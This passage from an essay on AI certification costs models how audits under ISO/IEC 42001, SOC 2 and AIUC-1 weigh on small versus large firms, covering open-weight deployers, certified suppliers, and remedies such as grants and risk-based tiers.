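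Suppose the firm that sells software for ranking job applications has ten employees and three products, and rents its language model. It would probably choose the top grade for high-risk uses, because its software affects people's rights, and for dependence on suppliers, because it rents its model. It could also get the top grade for the number of AI systems, since NSAI judges that number relative to the organisation's size and three products are a lot for ten people.

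NSAI doesn't state how much each grade adds to the price. But IAF treats high-risk activities and outsourced work as reasons to lengthen an ISO 9001 audit, and AI auditors must also consider both. A small firm with few people to interview can therefore still face a longer audit because its product carries risks and it relies on larger companies.

### The same certificate for three firms

Three hypothetical firms have 10, 100 and 5,000 staff, all working on AI. Each earns $20,000 of profit per employee from business customers. Audits cost $1,500 a day, and the first one takes 5, 12 and 33 days respectively. The 33-day figure is an assumption that keeps the ratio between the two larger firms' audit times the same as in IAF's table for ISO 9001. Each yearly check takes a third as long as the first audit. The remaining costs are assumptions that keep the first-time totals within the sellers'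 ranges.

| Yearly cost over the first three years | 10 staff | 100 staff | 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including staff time | $15,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Staff time and software to maintain the system | $15,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Audits | $4,200 | $10,000 | $27,500 |
| Total | $34,200 | $80,000 | $487,500 |
| Total per employee | $3,420 | $800 | $98 |
| Profit from business customers | $200,000 | $2 million | $100 million |
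| Adoption threshold | 17% | 4% | 0.5% |

The largest firm pays about 14 times as much for certification as the smallest but has 500 times the profit. If buyers who account for 10% of each firm's profit require the certificate, the two larger firms certify. The ten-person firm declines, because certification would cost it $34,200 and protect only $20,000 in profit. It loses those buyers but keeps the other 90% of its profit.

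If buyers that insist on certification account for 60% of the ten-person firm's profit, the firm certifies and is left with $165,800. It bears the added cost but keeps those buyers, if it can raise about $52,500 for preparation and the first audit. A start-up without profits needs investors to pay, and one that runs out of cash while waiting for the auditor may close even though certification would have paid off within three years.

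Once the ten-person firm has paid for its preparation, its threshold falls to about 9%. The cost of entering the market is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of staying, which favours firms that certified early.

#### Two or three certificates at once

CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* describes a healthcare company in Brisbane that spent $35,000 to add ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing ISO 27001 and ISO 9001 certificates, and estimates that a similar company without those certificates would have spent $70,000 to $90,000. The figures come from a seller and are presumably in Australian dollars, but a saving of half or more is plausible because the standards share much of their structure.

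Suppose buyers want SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, and the second and third each cost half as much as the first because some of the work overlaps. The ten-person firm's threshold doubles to 34%, while the largest firm's rises to only 1%. Without any overlap, the ten-person firm's threshold would reach 51%.

Some sellers, such as Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, have already added AIUC-1 to a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate (Fieldguide, 2026). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check whether a vendor with AIUC-1 also holds ISO 42001. This is sensible advice for buying an important agent, but it would be expensive for small vendors if every buyer followed it for every purchase.

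### Does the cost drive small firms out?

In 2021, Laura Bravi and Federica Murmura published a study comparing Italian firms of different sizes with ISO 9001 certification. According to *ISO 9001 Certification Motivations and Realized Benefits*, a summary by the certification company Smithers, firms with fewer than ten employees felt the rise in costs more than larger ones and had the most difficulty seeing benefits. Bravi and Murmura concluded that these barriers did not seem to prevent even the smallest companies from getting certified.

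The first finding fits the three-firm calculation, but the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds because the study covered only businesses that had already obtained the certificate. It could not show how many others had given up. A fair test would also follow uncertified firms and compare how they fared before and after their customers introduced the requirement.

Other research gives only indirect evidence of exclusion. The American carmakers did not shut out their uncertified suppliers, and the higher closure rate among uncertified companies in California may have had other causes. The trade research on ISO 9000 suggests that exporters in some countries lost sales, but it does not show how many of them were small.

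The evidence on AI certificates is mainly sellers' accounts of delayed or lost deals. DeepDelver's company lost deals despite having a SOC 2 report, so it needed better security rather than another certificate. Evidence of exclusion would be small developers giving up business customers or closing after a requirement took effect. If small certified firms only earned less or made their first large sale later, the requirement would have raised their costs or slowed them down. There is good evidence so far of higher costs and delays, but large-scale exclusion from the AI market is a prediction, and a reasonable one if most large buyers begin to require certification.

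### When a certificate helps an unknown firm

A bank may buy from Microsoft because its purchasing staff know the name. A ten-person firm lacks that reputation, but an accredited certificate gives the bank something else to rely on. Young car suppliers may have sought ISO 14001 certification to make up for the same lack of reputation. A certificate helps a small firm most while few rivals have one, but even when many do, it gives buyers one less reason to reject an unfamiliar firm.

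A certificate can also spare a developer from answering the same questions for each buyer. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits when they evaluate suppliers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, an announcement about a firm that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, says the certificate supports tenders and security reviews.

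Suppose a security questionnaire takes an employee 20 hours at $75 an hour, or $1,500. The ten-person firm would recover its yearly cost of $34,200 if the certificate replaced 23 questionnaires a year, or half of the work on 46. A firm that sells a $5,000 product to hundreds of companies might well save more than it spends. A firm with three hospital customers would not save enough on questionnaires, although a single hospital contract might be worth more than the certificate costs.

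These benefits depend on buyers dropping their own questions. The small Italian firms had difficulty seeing benefits, which suggests that buyers often keep asking, or that a very small firm has too few customers to save much.

### Open-weight models and the firms that deploy them

Certification would not pay for itself for some developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A university group that gives its model away, for example, has no sales to protect. It may also have nobody to answer a buyer's questions after the researchers have moved to other jobs.

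Publishers that sell a service have more reason to certify. Alibaba, for example, releases open-weight Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud business, so its cloud customers can ask for a certificate. But a certificate for the cloud service would not cover a copy of a model that someone downloaded and ran elsewhere.

A firm that deploys its own copy of a published model has to do most of the certification work. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may ask where the training data came from, which the publisher may not have disclosed. If the firm also retrains the model, it may take on several of the standard's roles. For a client with up to ten people, Sensiba estimates 6.5 audit days if the client has multiple roles and 3.5 if it only uses AI. At the average daily rate, the difference is $4,500.

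A downloaded open-weight model stays the same until the firm using it changes it, whereas a supplier can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. Tests of the downloaded version therefore stay relevant for longer, and other firms that use the same version can learn from them. If 200 firms split the cost of a $100,000 test equally, each would pay $500.

But each firm would rather wait for the others to pay, so a government, a foundation or a company that hosts many open-weight models may have to fund the test. A shared test also can't replace tests of the finished product, because retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a harmless model can become risky once it runs an agent with access to a customer's email. It is therefore sensible to test the published model once and require each deployer to test what it added.

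### Relying on a certified supplier

A small firm can avoid some of the work of certification by renting a model from a certified cloud company. A recruitment firm, for example, can file AWS's certificate as evidence that it chose its supplier carefully, and AWS can answer technical questions that a ten-person company could not.

Renting a model from a certified supplier may save a small developer little or no audit time. Sensiba defines an AI producer as a firm responsible for the full life cycle of products or services that use AI, which could include a company that builds its product around a rented model. The auditor also has to examine the connection between the developer and its supplier. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires certification bodies to ensure that the client's risk assessment covers services partly outside the scope of its certificate.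 A recruitment firm that rents a model from AWS, for example, has to explain what it would do if the model became worse at reading certain CVs, whatever certificates AWS holds.

Relying on certified suppliers can also make them harder to leave. Suppose the recruitment firm could save $6,000 a year by moving from AWS to a small hosting company without a certificate, but would then have to spend $8,000 a year on extra checks to satisfy its auditor and customers. The firm would stay with AWS even if AWS raised its price by almost $2,000 a year, and the small host would lose a customer it would have won on price.

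A certified supplier therefore helps a small product company but makes it harder for small suppliers to compete with large ones. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by accepting a supplier's test results in place of a certificate. The recruitment firm can protect itself by keeping its own set of test applications to run on another company's model when it wants to switch suppliers.

### Ways to lighten the burden

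Governments, buyers and the owners of standards could all reduce the cost of certification for small firms, but most ways of doing so would weaken the assurance it provides.

| Remedy | What a small firm saves | What it gives up in rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter checks for small firms | Much of the audit fee | Close scrutiny of small firms with dangerous products |
| Lighter checks for low-risk uses | Much of the audit fee, if its product is low-risk | Protection from vendors who understate their risks |
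| Shared evidence | Repeated tests and paperwork | An independent second look |
| Grants for preparation | Up to $45,000 in the example | Little, if the audit stays the same |
| Equivalent proof | The cost of a particular certificate | Easy comparison between suppliers |

The card networks let small merchants fill in a questionnaire, which makes sense because a shop that takes few card payments has few card numbers to lose. A developer's headcount is a much poorer guide to the harm its AI product can do, so AI certification should set its tiers mainly by risk. NSAI's questions about high-risk uses could be a starting point, though someone other than the applicant would have to confirm the answers.

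Sharing evidence between audits should save money without much loss if auditors still draw their own conclusions. NABCB's checklist allows certification bodies to combine an AI audit with audits of other management systems, as long as this does not reduce the quality of the audit. The accountants' programme with AIUC combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A mistake in the shared evidence could undermine both results, and a buyer who sees two clean reports may think that two auditors checked.

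Getting help from the certifier is a riskier way to save money. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's team assesses a firm's gaps and works with the firm to fix them before running the tests. A small developer may not need a consultant as a result, but the company that decides whether it passes has also helped it prepare. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from giving their clients this kind of advice.

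Grants best preserve the rigour of certification. If a government paid for the ten-person firm's preparation, the firm's threshold would fall from 17% to just under 10%. Some governments have already given firms financial help with ISO 9000. A government could also pay for the audit and assign the auditor at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This might make the audit stricter as well as cheaper for the firm. Taxpayers would pay, and some of the money would go to firms that would have got certified anyway.

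Buyers can act without waiting for a grant. A large bank with its own AI specialists can test a small supplier's agent and accept good results instead of a certificate. A school district probably lacks the staff to do this, so it has more reason to ask for a standard document. Either could sign a contract now that limits the data the supplier handles and requires a certificate within a year. The buyer would have no outside assurance until then, but the supplier would have income to pay for the audit.
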